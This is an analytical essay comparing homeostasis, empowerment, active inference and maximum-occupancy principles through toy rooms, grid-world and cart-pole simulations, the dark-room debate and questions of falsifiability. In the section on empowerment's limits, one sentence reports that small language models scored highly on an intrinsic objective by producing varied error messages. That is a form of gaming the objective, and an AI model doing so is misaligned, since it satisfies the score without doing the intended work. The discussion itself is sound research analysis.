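Hafner and colleagues concede that their formula can describe any system that has settled into stable behaviour if the researcher uses that behaviour as the target. They offer it mainly as a way to compare and design objectives, and their paper contains no experiments. They do suggest that intelligent agents have especially flexible models as their targets, and this hypothesis, unlike the formula, could turn out to be false.

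### Entropy under a constraint

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all increase entropy subject to some constraint. An empowered agent has many actions to choose from, but its observations must reveal which one it took. In active inference, expected free energy has the form

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(s,o \mid \pi)\big] - H\big(q(s \mid \pi)\big)$$

so the agent seeks varied states, but its model has to make those states and the resulting observations probable.

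In 2021, Friston and several co-authors claimed that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. The claim does not apply to the choice between rooms X and Y, because their plans differ in risk. It can be tested directly with a third room, Z, which has two buttons that both light the left lamp. With flat preferences, every plan in rooms Y and Z has a risk of 0.69 nats, yet empowerment is 1 bit in room Y and zero in room Z.

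The 2021 argument uses a broader objective that also rewards the agent for keeping its choice of plan uncertain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] - H\big(q(\pi)\big)$$

If the agent chooses evenly between the buttons, this comes to −0.69 in room X and zero in rooms Y and Z. Lower scores are still better, so the agent prefers room X and has no preference between the other two. The extra term rewards having two buttons, even if they do the same thing.

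Kiefer's own derivation has the same problem. He starts by writing the mutual information between plans and observations as $H(\pi) - H(O \mid \pi)$. This is a mistake, because mutual information is the entropy of one variable minus the conditional entropy of the same variable, as in the identities he lists earlier. The correct expression is either $H(O) - H(O \mid \pi)$ or $H(\pi) - H(\pi \mid O)$. In room Z, his version gives 1 bit for two buttons that make no difference.

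With full observation and a single step, the mistaken expression equals the maximum occupancy score with $\beta = -1$. Kiefer mentions elsewhere that a negative $\beta$ makes maximum occupancy approximate empowerment, because the agent then avoids unpredictable outcomes. The approximation works for choosing between rooms X and Y but fails for choosing between Y and Z. It is reliable only when different actions have different results.

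Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint. Its simulated agents avoid death because the programmer treats death as a state with no entropy. When a real organism dies, its body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which increases entropy, so an agent that valued every kind of entropy should find death attractive. The simulated agents avoid it only because the model separates their actions from the rest of the world and so builds in their continued existence. Kiefer compares this to the requirement in active inference that an agent seek evidence for its own model.

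This is a serious problem for versions with a positive $\beta$, which reward unpredictable changes in the world. With $\beta = 0$, only the agent's own choices count, and a decaying body makes no choices. The separation between actions and the world is still an assumption, but it is also part of models of empowerment and active inference. This shared assumption is not enough to turn maximum occupancy into active inference.

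### What would settle the question

A derivation would have to show that one principle, with its settings fixed in advance, leads to the same choices as another in every world of some specified kind. The settings must not already contain the answer, as they would if a researcher used an empowered agent's behaviour as the target of a divergence. Some derivations meet this standard. As Kiefer notes, Tiomkin and colleagues generalised empowerment by varying how long the agent acts and how long it waits before observing the result. When the agent acts only at the first step, their formula corresponds to a version of Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropic forces for an agent with control.

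Empowerment cannot be similarly derived from expected free energy in the one-step case, because expected free energy evaluates the outcomes of one plan at a time, while empowerment depends on how the outcomes of all the available plans differ. The third room shows this. Pressing the left button in room Y has the same result as pressing either button in room Z, so expected free energy gives those plans the same score whatever the agent's preferences. An agent that prefers the left lamp will therefore be indifferent between the two rooms, and one that prefers the right lamp will be indifferent between room Y and a room where both buttons light the right one. No preference between the lamps can make the agent choose room Y over all the others, as an empowerment maximiser would.

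A designer could add a preference for being in rooms with many distinct options, but this would just make empowerment one of the agent's preferences. A more promising approach is to make the agent uncertain about its future needs. Suppose it will need one of the lamps, each equally likely, and will find out which only after entering a room. In room Y it can always light the right lamp, but in rooms X and Z it can do so only half the time. A homeostatic agent would then choose room Y, as would an active inference agent with strong enough preferences. If a theorem showed which kinds of uncertainty always make the most empowered state the best one, it would derive empowerment from a concern with future needs, at least in those cases.

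Which quantity best describes real behaviour is a separate question, which experiments could address. Biehl and colleagues call for tests in which the motives predict different behaviour, and a choice between rooms like these would be one. The experimenter would have to make sure that the animal had learned how the buttons worked and did not value either lamp for another reason. Otherwise, an animal that chose room X might still be looking for a pattern in the lamps, and an animal that chose room Y might simply like one of the lamps.

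## The same worlds under different principles

Researchers can simulate agents that have the same body and world but maximise different quantities. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) does this in a grid world and with a cart that balances a pole. It reports that agents following empowerment or the free-energy principle stayed within a small set of states and actions, while agents maximising occupancy continued to explore. The 2024 paper by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describes a comparison in both kinds of world in more detail.

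### Four rooms and a pole

The 2024 grid had four rooms with a food source in each. Its 104 cells and 101 energy levels gave 10,504 states.

The empowerment agent started with 30 units of energy in the centre of a room. It followed the greedy rule with a five-step horizon. While it had plenty of energy, it favoured the middle of the room. When its energy ran low, it went to the food, and it alternated between the two for the rest of the run.

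The active inference agent planned 200 steps ahead. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave it almost flat preferences, with a tiny extra preference for being at the food, and it settled on a single food cell. In a world without chance, this follows from the formula. Each action $a$ has one certain result $s'$, so its expected free energy for that step is just the surprise of the result under the agent's preferences:

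$$G(a) = -\ln \tilde p(s')$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising a reward of $\ln \tilde p(s')$. The food cell gives the best reward at every step, however small the extra preference for it is, so the agent has no reason to leave.

If the agent preferred all living states equally, every action that kept it alive would score the same. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that such an agent only maximises its survival, and its behaviour varies only when actions tie. If it broke ties at random, it could wander over much of the grid as long as it ate in time. The agent's narrow range in this experiment therefore depends on its small preference for food.

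In the cart experiment, the active inference agent did have flat preferences over all the states in which it was alive, but it still visited a less varied set of states than the maximum occupancy agent at every horizon tested. With long horizons, it behaved much like the survival agent in the earlier experiments. The empowerment agent considered sequences of three pushes, each lasting 0.2 seconds, and kept the pole close to upright. Its movements varied only because it estimated empowerment from 300 random samples, and they became even more predictable when the estimate was more precise.

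Part of this difference is true by definition, since only the maximum occupancy score rewards an agent for randomness in its actions. The simulation also shows that this randomness took the agent through all four rooms, when it could have produced only jitter around one food source. The three-way comparison is based on maps of the states each agent visited, without figures for how much of the grid each one covered.

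The result might also differ for the version of active inference described in the last section, which adds a reward for keeping the agent's choice of plan uncertain. With flat preferences and no chance events, every plan that keeps the agent alive has the same expected free energy, so this agent would spread its choices over all those plans, much as a maximum occupancy agent does.

### Two hidden food sources

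In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), Manolis Mylonas and Rubén Moreno-Bote compared the principles on the five-by-five grid described earlier, which has two food sources. The agent has to stand on a source to see whether that source is full. It can store up to 30 units of energy and gains 15 from a meal. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling.

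For an agent at an empty source, waiting is usually safer than travelling to the other source, eight steps away. In eight steps the empty source has an 83% chance of refilling at least once, while the other will be full only about half the time when the agent arrives. Waiting still carries some risk, because about one time in 650 a source that has just emptied stays empty for 30 steps, which is as long as a full store of energy lasts.

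All three agents used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the food. The maximum occupancy agent valued only the variety of its actions ($\beta = 0$). Like the active inference agent, it had a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The active inference agent was built to avoid only zero energy, to which the researchers assigned a probability of one in a million. They also varied the agent's precision $d$, which determines how strictly it follows its scores.

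Raising the precision from 0.5 to 10 lengthened the active inference agent's average life from about 540 steps to about 4,900. It also reduced the entropy of the agent's position from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, equivalent to going from spending equal time in each of 15 cells to spending equal time in each of 2. At the lowest precision, the agent travelled between the sources several times per thousand steps. At a precision of 2.5, only 5% of agents ever reached the second source, and at 10, the agent spent 99.8% of its time on one source.

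The fairest comparison is at a precision of 0.8, where the two agents lived about equally long and chose their actions about equally randomly:

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time one step from a source | 32% | 37% |
| Time two or more steps from a source | 42% | 22% |

The maximum occupancy agent thus made a trip about every 75 steps, compared with every 260 for the active inference agent. No precision setting made the active inference agent travel as often or spread its time as widely. The maximum occupancy agent still spent more of its time at the food sources than the 8% it would have spent there if it had divided its time equally among all 25 cells.

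One similarity between the agents was that both varied their actions more when they had more energy. The maximum occupancy agent did so above about 15 units and headed more directly for food below that level. The active inference agent's actions became steadily more varied as its energy rose, at every precision plotted. An animal that plays when fed and goes more directly for food when hungry would therefore fit either principle.

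The experiment also shows that random choices do not necessarily lead to exploration. At a precision of 2.5, a well-fed active inference agent's choices still had 60% of the maximum entropy, yet it almost never reached the other food source. Its most likely step was usually towards the food it already had, so its random steps did not take it far.

The empowerment agent went to one source and explored a little around it, much as the active inference agent did, but this may be because of its horizon. It looked only five steps ahead, so from one source it could not take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not try a longer horizon because the number of action sequences grows too quickly.

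They also report similar results for a version in which a visit could change a source's chance of emptying. However, the parameters they list give a 20% chance with or without a visit, so either the list contains an error or this version repeats the first.

### The price of a trip

Moreno-Bote helped develop the maximum occupancy principle and co-wrote all three comparisons. This is a reason to look closely at how he and his colleagues set up the rival agents, although they describe most of their choices openly.

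The flat preferences are the most important choice. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote wanted to build as little structure as possible into the active inference agent, which makes it comparable with an agent that has no preferences. But active inference uses preferences to represent what an organism is like. Someone modelling a foraging animal might give the agent preferences for particular places or for a certain energy level, which would change how it moves. The experiment therefore tests active inference with almost none of the content its supporters would normally supply.

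The number of trips between the sources may depend as much on where the informative observations are as on the principle. A trip passes through seven cells that are each 0.69 nats more ambiguous than a source, so ambiguity alone penalises it by nearly 5 nats. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that an active inference agent would explore more broadly in a richer world, with uncertainty in many places.

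A third setting is the penalty for death. A dead agent stays dead, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total penalty is 100 times the penalty for one step. If the agent expects zero energy with a probability of one in a million, the total should be 1,382 nats. The researchers used 100 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. With 1,382, the agent lived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid. They chose the lower value because it let the agent survive and explore.

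This choice probably helped the active inference agent to roam, so it does not simply favour maximum occupancy. Oddly, though, a life spent entirely away from the food would score worse than death, because the penalty per step is 1.39 nats of ambiguity for being away from both sources and only 1 nat for being dead.

### Spins on a lattice

Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, compared a different set of measures in a group. They used the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, on a 50 by 50 square lattice. Each site has a spin that points up or down, and its energy is lower when more of its four neighbours point the same way. The coupling strength $J$ determines how strongly neighbours influence each other. The spins flip freely when $J$ is small, but as it increases past a critical value the lattice becomes ordered, until nearly all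 the spins line up. Near the critical value, a small disturbance can have effects far away. Flocks of birds and other groups often seem to operate near such a point, and Chen and Prokopenko wanted to know what a group gains by doing so.

They treated each site as an agent that senses its own energy and either flips its spin or leaves it alone. The sites do not plan, because a fixed rule gives the probability of each flip. They asked which coupling strength would do best under evolution if each measure in turn defined fitness. For each value of $J$, they averaged the results of 20 simulations of 20 million steps.

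In this model, a site whose neighbours are evenly split has zero one-step empowerment, because flipping leaves its energy unchanged. Otherwise, a flip reverses the sign of the energy and empowerment is 1 bit. The average empowerment in bits therefore equals the probability that the neighbours are not evenly split. Without coupling, this is 10 in 16, or 0.625 bit, and it approaches 1 bit as the coupling becomes strong and the spins line up. In an aligned lattice, each site's potential empowerment is at its maximum, but its effective empowerment is close to zero because the site almost never flips.

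Chen and Prokopenko's measure for active inference also favoured strong coupling. It included only the uncertainty about a site's reading given the site's action and the average spin of the whole lattice, and this uncertainty is small when all the sites are in the same situation. The measure left out preferences, and therefore the risk term that separated active inference from empowerment in the two-room example. The two principles may agree here because of that omission.

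Predictive information, which measures how well one sensor reading predicts the next, was higher with weak coupling and fell almost to zero with strong coupling. It peaked close to the critical point under one standard rule for flipping, and as the coupling approached zero under another.

The fourth measure was thermodynamic efficiency, the amount of order that a group gains for the work needed to change its coupling:

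$$\eta(J) = \frac{-\,dS/dJ}{dW/dJ}$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the whole lattice and $W$ is the work, in suitable units. Chen and Prokopenko argue that this efficiency peaks at the critical point, as earlier studies found in models of swarms, cities and epidemics, and they propose it as the reason why groups settle there. Like the studies of maximum occupancy, this comparison comes from supporters of one of the competing measures. The peak is also partly a consequence of the definition, since the entropy of the lattice changes fastest with coupling near the critical point.

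### A neutral test

None of these comparisons includes a homeostatic agent, although homeostasis is the oldest of the principles and makes the clearest prediction about a well-fed animal. A neutral test would add one, and supporters of each principle would have to agree on that principle's settings before anyone ran the simulation.

In the grid with two food sources, the empowerment agent would need a horizon of at least eight steps, the distance between the sources. It would have to evaluate 390,625 action sequences for each state or use an approximation for long horizons. The active inference agent should have several sets of preferences, including some based on the normal life of a real animal. The world should also contain things to learn in places without food.

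The measure of success needs as much care. Measuring the variety of places visited would favour a maximum occupancy agent, which tries to increase something close to that. Measuring length of life would favour the active inference agent, whose only preference was close to staying alive. Comparing both agents with a record of how a real animal moves through a similar world would not favour either in advance.

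Another useful addition would be an agent that earns a reward for survival and a bonus for varied actions. With $\beta = 0$, the maximum occupancy agent already has this bonus but no survival reward. If adding the survival reward did not change its behaviour, we could not tell from the experiment whether an animal seeks variety for its own sake or also values staying alive.

The table lists each principle's predictions under the settings its supporters usually choose. The predictions about noise depend most on those settings. For example, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues disturbed the movements of their simulated four-legged body in one half of its arena. Agents with $\beta = 0$ showed no clear preference between the halves when the disturbances were small, but avoided the noisy half when the disturbances were large enough to cause falls. Agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time in the noisy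 half.

| Principle | When sated | When in need | In noisy places | Near death | How variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis | Rests, or prevents a future deficit | Corrects the deficit, more urgently the larger it is | Avoids noise that threatens a vital quantity | Tries to return to the safe range, with no extra aversion to death unless the designer adds a penalty | Low once it has learned what works |
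| Empowerment | Moves to the position with the most options within reach and stays | Seeks food once starvation falls within its horizon | Avoids noise that makes the results of its actions unreliable | Moves away if it can foresee the loss of control | Low, apart from ties |
| Active inference | Stays near preferred outcomes, and explores if it can still learn something | Seeks the preferred outcome, or information about how to reach it | Avoids unreliable observations, but may seek unpredictable outcomes if its preferences are flat | Avoids death as strongly as its preferences require | Low at high precision, higher at low precision |
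| Maximum occupancy, $\beta = 0$ | Roams | Goes directly to food | Avoids noise only if it endangers later choices | Almost always takes the safe action, if it values the future enough | High when safe, low in danger |
| Maximum occupancy, $\beta > 0$ | Roams, and seeks unpredictable surroundings | Goes to food, though noise may distract it | Seeks noise, unless the danger outweighs its value | Takes more risks where outcomes are unpredictable | High when safe, low in danger |

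## Whether a goal has been put in by hand

Researchers must choose settings for each of these principles before it predicts anything. A critic can therefore suspect that a set point, a preference or a definition of death already contains the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Critics have raised this suspicion most often about the free-energy principle, because without such settings it seems to favour behaviour that no healthy animal shows.

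### The dark room

An agent that avoids surprise could stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing happens and it could predict everything it senses. People and animals do not look for rooms like this, and people find them unbearable after a while. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

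They answer that surprise depends on the creature. An animal that expects to eat, see and move will find a long stay in an empty room very surprising. Suppose one species spends 1% of its time in total darkness and another spends 90%. A moment of darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 nats for the first species and 0.11 for the second. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the bat as an animal that might expect to be in a dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes this point by distinguishing $H(S)$, the plain entropy of the agent's states, from $H(S \mid m)$, their entropy relative to the agent's model $m$. That model can include expectations from natural selection, such as an aversion to dehydration.

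The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that this gives the agent a reason to leave, but they think the theory has to give up too much to provide it. They are criticising predictive processing, a family of theories closely related to the free-energy principle, in which the mind's basic aim is to reduce prediction errors. Hunger alone does not solve the problem, because hunger is predictable. As the philosopher Colin Klein had pointed out, someone lying in the dark could correctly predict growing hungrier and then dying. To have a reason to leave, the agent needs to predict that it will *not* go hungry, or that it will not stay.

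A theorist who can add predictions like these can explain any behaviour. The theorist can say that people dance because they predict that they will not stand still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute from the 1950s. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, saying for example that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that such an explanation is empty if it fits every possible behaviour.

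They also ask why the agent should act at all. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the prediction error either by drinking or by dropping the prediction, which may be easier. A theorist could stop the agent from revising the prediction, but people sometimes choose not to drink when thirsty, as in a religious fast. Adding an exception for every such case would turn the prediction into a description of what people have already done.

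Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents hold "optimistic predictions" with different degrees of confidence, or precision. The body keeps expecting enough glucose during a famine, and this drives the search for food. A hunger striker has a social expectation that temporarily outweighs the signals from the body. Whether an agent acts or changes its mind depends on which expectation is more precise. They cite placebos as evidence that confident expectations can affect the body, since a placebo's effect on pain varies when experimenters change how confident people are of relief.

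In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone object that optimism presupposes desires. One person would be optimistic to predict a feast with friends, and another to predict a day of solitary meditation, because they want different things. Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the theory to explain. If expectations fulfil themselves, someone who expects to drink too much tonight should drink more, but that person may instead ask friends to prevent it.

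The formula for expected free energy can represent the pessimist, who expects to drink heavily but would prefer not to, because it contains two distributions. The forecast $q(o \mid \pi)$ can give heavy drinking a high probability while the preferences $\tilde p(o)$ give it a low one. But these look very much like a belief and a desire, which predictive processing was supposed to replace with a single state.

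Another answer relies on curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent will accept some surprise now because it has to learn about the world to avoid surprise later. Take an agent with flat preferences over five observations, blackness and four views. In the room it is certain to see blackness, which gives an expected free energy of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. Outside, it could be in any of four places, each with its own view, and expected free energy falls to $\ln 5 - \ln 4 = 0.22$ nats. The agent prefers the lower value, so it leaves. Once it can predict each view, expected free energy outside rises to 1.61 nats and the agent has no reason to stay out.

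Seth and colleagues also say that the incentive to explore arises naturally from the mathematics. But three of the four had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which their letter cites, that this incentive comes from how expected free energy was defined. Sun and Firestone point out that the letter doesn't specify how far ahead an agent looks. The predictions could differ over a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, though rereading a favourite poem teaches the reader very little over any of these periods.

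### Avoiding surprise in an unstable world

One way to find out how much work the expectations do is to leave them out. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), built agents that start each episode without any preferred states. The agent learns what to expect only from what has happened so far in the episode, and its reward is

$$r_t = \ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

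where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the parameters of a simple statistical model fitted to the earlier states. The program refits the model after every step. It also gives the model's parameters to the policy, so the agent can take into account how its actions will change its own expectations.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can build a shelter. If four kinds of weather are equally common, the robot accumulates 1.39 nats of surprise per hour by staying outside. If the unfamiliar sights involved in building a shelter add an extra 10 nats, and almost nothing changes inside, building it results in less total surprise after about seven hours.

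The researchers chose worlds that become disordered if the agent does nothing useful. In the video game *Tetris*, falling pieces pile up until the player loses, unless the player clears rows by filling them. Clearing rows kept the board in a familiar state. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played without dying and did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid death. In the shooting game *Doom*, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

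Agents rewarded for novelty did the opposite. In *Tetris* they made an increasing variety of block patterns and their scores got worse, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable a world is by comparing the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimiser and a novelty seeker with that of an agent acting at random. In *Tetris*, the surprise minimiser's entropy was 11.9 lower than the random agent's and the novelty seeker's was 1.5 higher, so most of the available change was towards order. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the figures were 2.9 lower and 17.2 higher. They expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games, where a surprise minimiser can often keep surprise low by doing very little.

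In another test, enemies chased the agent through a house. The house had a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. The trained agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for much less later. It learned this strategy only when the researchers added a bonus for exploration, because it did not otherwise explore well enough to reach the safe room.

These results answer part of Sun and Firestone's objection. An agent does not need a built-in expectation of being active, because in an unstable world activity can be the only way to avoid surprise. But the safe room that the agent works hard to reach is effectively a dark room, because little happens there and the reward gives the agent no reason to leave. The experiments therefore don't explain why an agent would be active in a comfortable world.

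The designer also keeps much influence over the agent's behaviour. Berseth and colleagues say that what the agent senses strongly affects what it does, so a designer could set a task by choosing its observations. They also deliberately inserted a goal by starting the statistical model with a picture of a *Tetris* board in a pattern such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble the picture.

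### Where survival comes from

A dead agent would encounter even less surprise than one in a dark room. If states are discrete, the reward in *SMiRL* is never above zero, so an agent that received no reward after death would do best to die at once. Berseth and colleagues report the number of deaths per episode, which suggests that the game continued after each one. Continuing the game after a death may matter as much for survival as the reward does.

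The homeostatic and active inference agents have survival written into their settings. The homeostatic agent has set points, and the active inference agent has preferences that make death improbable. The programmer chooses how improbable, and in the grid with two hidden food sources, this choice affected both how long the agent lived and how widely it roamed.

Empowerment and maximum occupancy have no such term. Their agents avoid death because it is an absorbing state with a score of zero. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* calls this a hidden constraint in maximum occupancy, since physical death increases entropy. One could reply that death removes an agent's options. To test both claims, the table gives the one-step score, in nats, for a living agent with five actions, each of which always leads to a different result, and for a dead agent modelled in three ways.

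| | Empowerment | Maximum occupancy, $\beta = 0$ | Maximum occupancy, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Dead, with one action, and nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead, with five actions that do nothing | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Dead, with one action, while the body decays into any of 1,000 equally likely states | 0 | 0 | 6.91 |

Empowerment is zero in every model of death because a dead agent's actions make no difference to what follows. An empowerment maximiser could work this out from how the world behaves. For maximum occupancy with $\beta = 0$, the programmer has to remove the dead agent's actions, which is reasonable but still something added by hand. With $\beta = 1$, even removing the actions is not enough, because a decaying body scores better than a living one, so the objection that there is a hidden constraint is correct.

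A later paper by Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Kiefer and Daniel Polani, one of the originators of empowerment, defines death from the agent's side. An agent is dead when its own ability to act and recover has fallen to zero, even if someone else might restore parts of its body. They treat this as the extreme case of a loss of options that comes in degrees. For example, taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, but smashing the jar is not. An agent that cared about such differences would not need a programmer to draw a sharp line between life and death.

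In the simulations of maximum occupancy, the programmers chose which states counted as death, and that choice explains some of the behaviour. A leaning pole or a low torso counted as death, so the agents had to keep the pole up or stay on their feet, and could choose only how to move while doing so. A real animal can lie down and get up again. Klyubin and colleagues' agent balanced its pole without any such rule.

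### What empowerment leaves open

However, that experiment had its own hidden choice, which was to let the agent sense only the angle of the pole. If it had also sensed the cart's position, it would still have controlled something after the pole fell, and its empowerment would not have dropped to zero. Similarly, Ji and colleagues had to leave health and hunger out of the calculation to get sensible behaviour in Craftax-Classic.

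The range of actions matters too. Belikov considers an agent whose action is a number and whose next observation is that number plus random noise. If the actions typically have size $\sigma$ and the noise has size $N$, the empowerment is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big(1 + \sigma^2/N^2\big)$$

Actions ten times as large as the noise give 3.33 bits, and actions twenty times as large give 4.32. An agent that could extend its range would gain about 1 bit from each doubling, just by acting more forcefully. Belikov suggests limiting the range. An animal's muscles already do this, but for a simulated robot the limit is one more number for the engineer to choose.

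Another of his examples shows that if the horizon is too short, empowerment can be zero even though the agent has control. An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1. It always observes 0 after the first choice. After the second, it observes 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. With a horizon of one step, its empowerment at the start is zero, because the next observation will be 0 whatever it does. With a horizon of two steps, its empowerment is 1 bit. At the second choice, a one-step horizon is enough only if the agent remembers the first. If it chose at random and has forgotten, its second choice gives it no control over the result.

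Even with reasonable sensors, actions and horizon, the agent may value the wrong kind of control. Belikov suggests that it could become fixated on a switch with many settings, because such a switch is easy to operate and responds predictably. In the grid where an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A switch that it could set to any of 100 positions in a single action would give it at least 6.64 bits, even if the positions affected nothing else. The agent should therefore go to the switch and stay there. It would not lose interest as the switch became familiar, whereas an agent seeking novelty would. A notebook could have the same effect, because ten letters chosen at random from an alphabet of 26 carry 47 bits if the agent can read them later.

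Belikov has not tested this in an experiment, but Song and colleagues saw something similar when small language models scored highly by producing varied error messages. The switch is another example of useless control, which empowerment does not distinguish from useful control. A homeostatic agent would ignore the switch because it affects no vital quantity.

Belikov doubts that a better agent could solve the problem and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and below a critical level the agent's movements would become unreliable or some of its actions would stop working. Its empowerment would then fall, giving it a reason to recharge. This would only interrupt the fixation, since a recharged agent could go straight back to the switch. The agent would also need a horizon long enough to foresee this loss while it could still reach a charger.

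### Can the free-energy principle be wrong?

If a theorist can choose the settings after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour can count against the principle. Andrew Sims treats the dark room problem as several worries, including whether predictive processing has any empirical content. In the blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its proponents agree. He doesn't consider this fatal, because every mathematical theorem is a tautology in the same sense, and physicists keep needing Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities. But he says that every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without free energy.

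His simplest example is a thermostat, which can be described as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. An engineer working out what happens when two thermostats must both switch on before the heater starts will think about feedback, and describing the system in terms of prediction only makes the problem harder. It also obscures the difference between a thermostat and a weather forecast, which predicts the weather without affecting it.

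Defenders reply that the free-energy principle is not a hypothesis. Seth and colleagues describe it as a framework whose value lies in generating models that experiments can test, such as models of where people look next. Sun and Firestone quote Friston as saying in an interview that calling a framework falsifiable is a "category error". A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion, is also almost a tautology.

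Byrnes answers that nobody would claim stars burn hydrogen *because of* Hamiltonian mechanics. Similarly, the free-energy principle cannot show that an organism learns a model of its surroundings. The principle would apply even to an organism in a perfectly uniform environment, where there would be nothing to learn.

The defenders are right that a framework and a hypothesis need different kinds of test. But if the failure of a particular model does not count against the principle, the success of one cannot count as evidence for it. Sun and Firestone add that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework explains. No experiment can refute the concept of reinforcement, but psychologists did reject the claim that it accounts for all behaviour. Klein's reply sets a stricter standard, under which a theory of the brain must not only match behaviour but also describe how a real brain works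 within its limits of space, speed and energy.

Byrnes makes a claim of this stricter kind, which neuroscientists could test. He concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms to change its predictions and to change the world, even if one equation covers both. His reason is that after a failed prediction, the agent can see from the observation what it should have predicted, but after a failed action it can't see which other action would have succeeded.

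### Fixing the settings first

Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that once a researcher has specified an organism's body, its surroundings and the conditions it needs to survive, everything else must follow from reducing long-term prediction error. This condition would answer much of the criticism, and it would be fair to apply it to the other principles too. The table suggests where the settings could come from and what would then count as a failure.

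| Principle | Settings | How to fix them in advance | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis | List of needs and set points | Measure the body | A well-supplied animal keeps working for something that affects none of the listed needs, now or later |
| Empowerment | Sensors, actions and horizon | Study the animal's anatomy and what it can tell apart, and estimate the horizon from a different task | The animal avoids places where it has more control, although they cost it nothing |
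| Active inference | Preferences and precision | Measure the range of states in which the animal survives, and estimate precision from a different task | The animal keeps leaving a place that meets its preferences and has nothing more to teach it |
| Maximum occupancy | Absorbing states, discount factor and $\beta$ | Find out which injuries are fatal, and estimate the other two from a different task | A safe, well-fed animal repeats one routine when variety costs nothing |

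Preferences are the hardest of these to set fairly. If a researcher derives them from how often an animal enters each state in normal life, the prediction can be circular. An animal that avoids dark rooms will rarely be recorded in one, and the theory will then "predict" that it avoids them. To prevent this, the researcher has to limit the preferences to quantities vital to survival, or record the animal in one environment and predict its behaviour in another.

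When preferences are limited to vital quantities, another of Sun and Firestone's thought experiments becomes a useful test. They imagine a dark room with a drip of water and nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the temperature right, and they doubt that anyone would stay. A homeostatic agent would have no reason to leave, and neither would an active inference agent that already knew what was outside. An empowerment maximiser would leave if it could do more elsewhere within its horizon. A maximum occupancy agent would go in and out if it was safe outside.

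## Whether keeping options open prepares an agent for later tasks

An empowerment maximiser in an empty room walks to the middle and waits. Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment leads to behaviour, such as this waiting, that helps with a wide range of goals, even though its definition mentions no task. However, they note that an empowerment maximiser will not go to the state a designer wants if that state is not highly empowered. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for an agent that seeks empowerment until it receives a task and then pursues the task.

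Suppose the agent in the five-by-five room will have to walk to one of the 25 cells, each equally likely. The walk takes 2.4 steps on average from the centre and 4 from a corner.

Klyubin and colleagues made a similar argument about the pole on the cart. An agent with an upright pole can easily let it fall to the right if an engineer later wants that, but the cart can't raise a fallen pole. They conclude that a highly empowered state is a good place to wait for a "suddenly emerging goal".

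The pole is an easy case because an agent that starts with it upright can reach every position open to an agent that starts with it fallen. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the general rule. If the futures an agent can bring about from one state include all those it can bring about from another, the first state is at least as good for every task, and no reasonable measure of options will rank it lower. (With discounting, a task that pays for every moment the pole is down slightly favours a pole that has already fallen.)

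For most pairs of states, neither state's set of possible futures contains the other's, and which state is better depends on which tasks are likely. If nine in ten tasks send the agent to one corner of the room and the rest send it to the opposite corner, the agent needs 0.8 steps on average when it waits in the favoured corner and 4 when it waits in the centre.

### The set of reachable futures

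Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (a separate paper from the one on SEE), turned the hypothesis into theorems. They describe a future by its state occupancy, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state:

$$p(s_+) = \sum_{t \ge 0} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s_+ \text{ under policy } \pi \text{ from } s_0)$$

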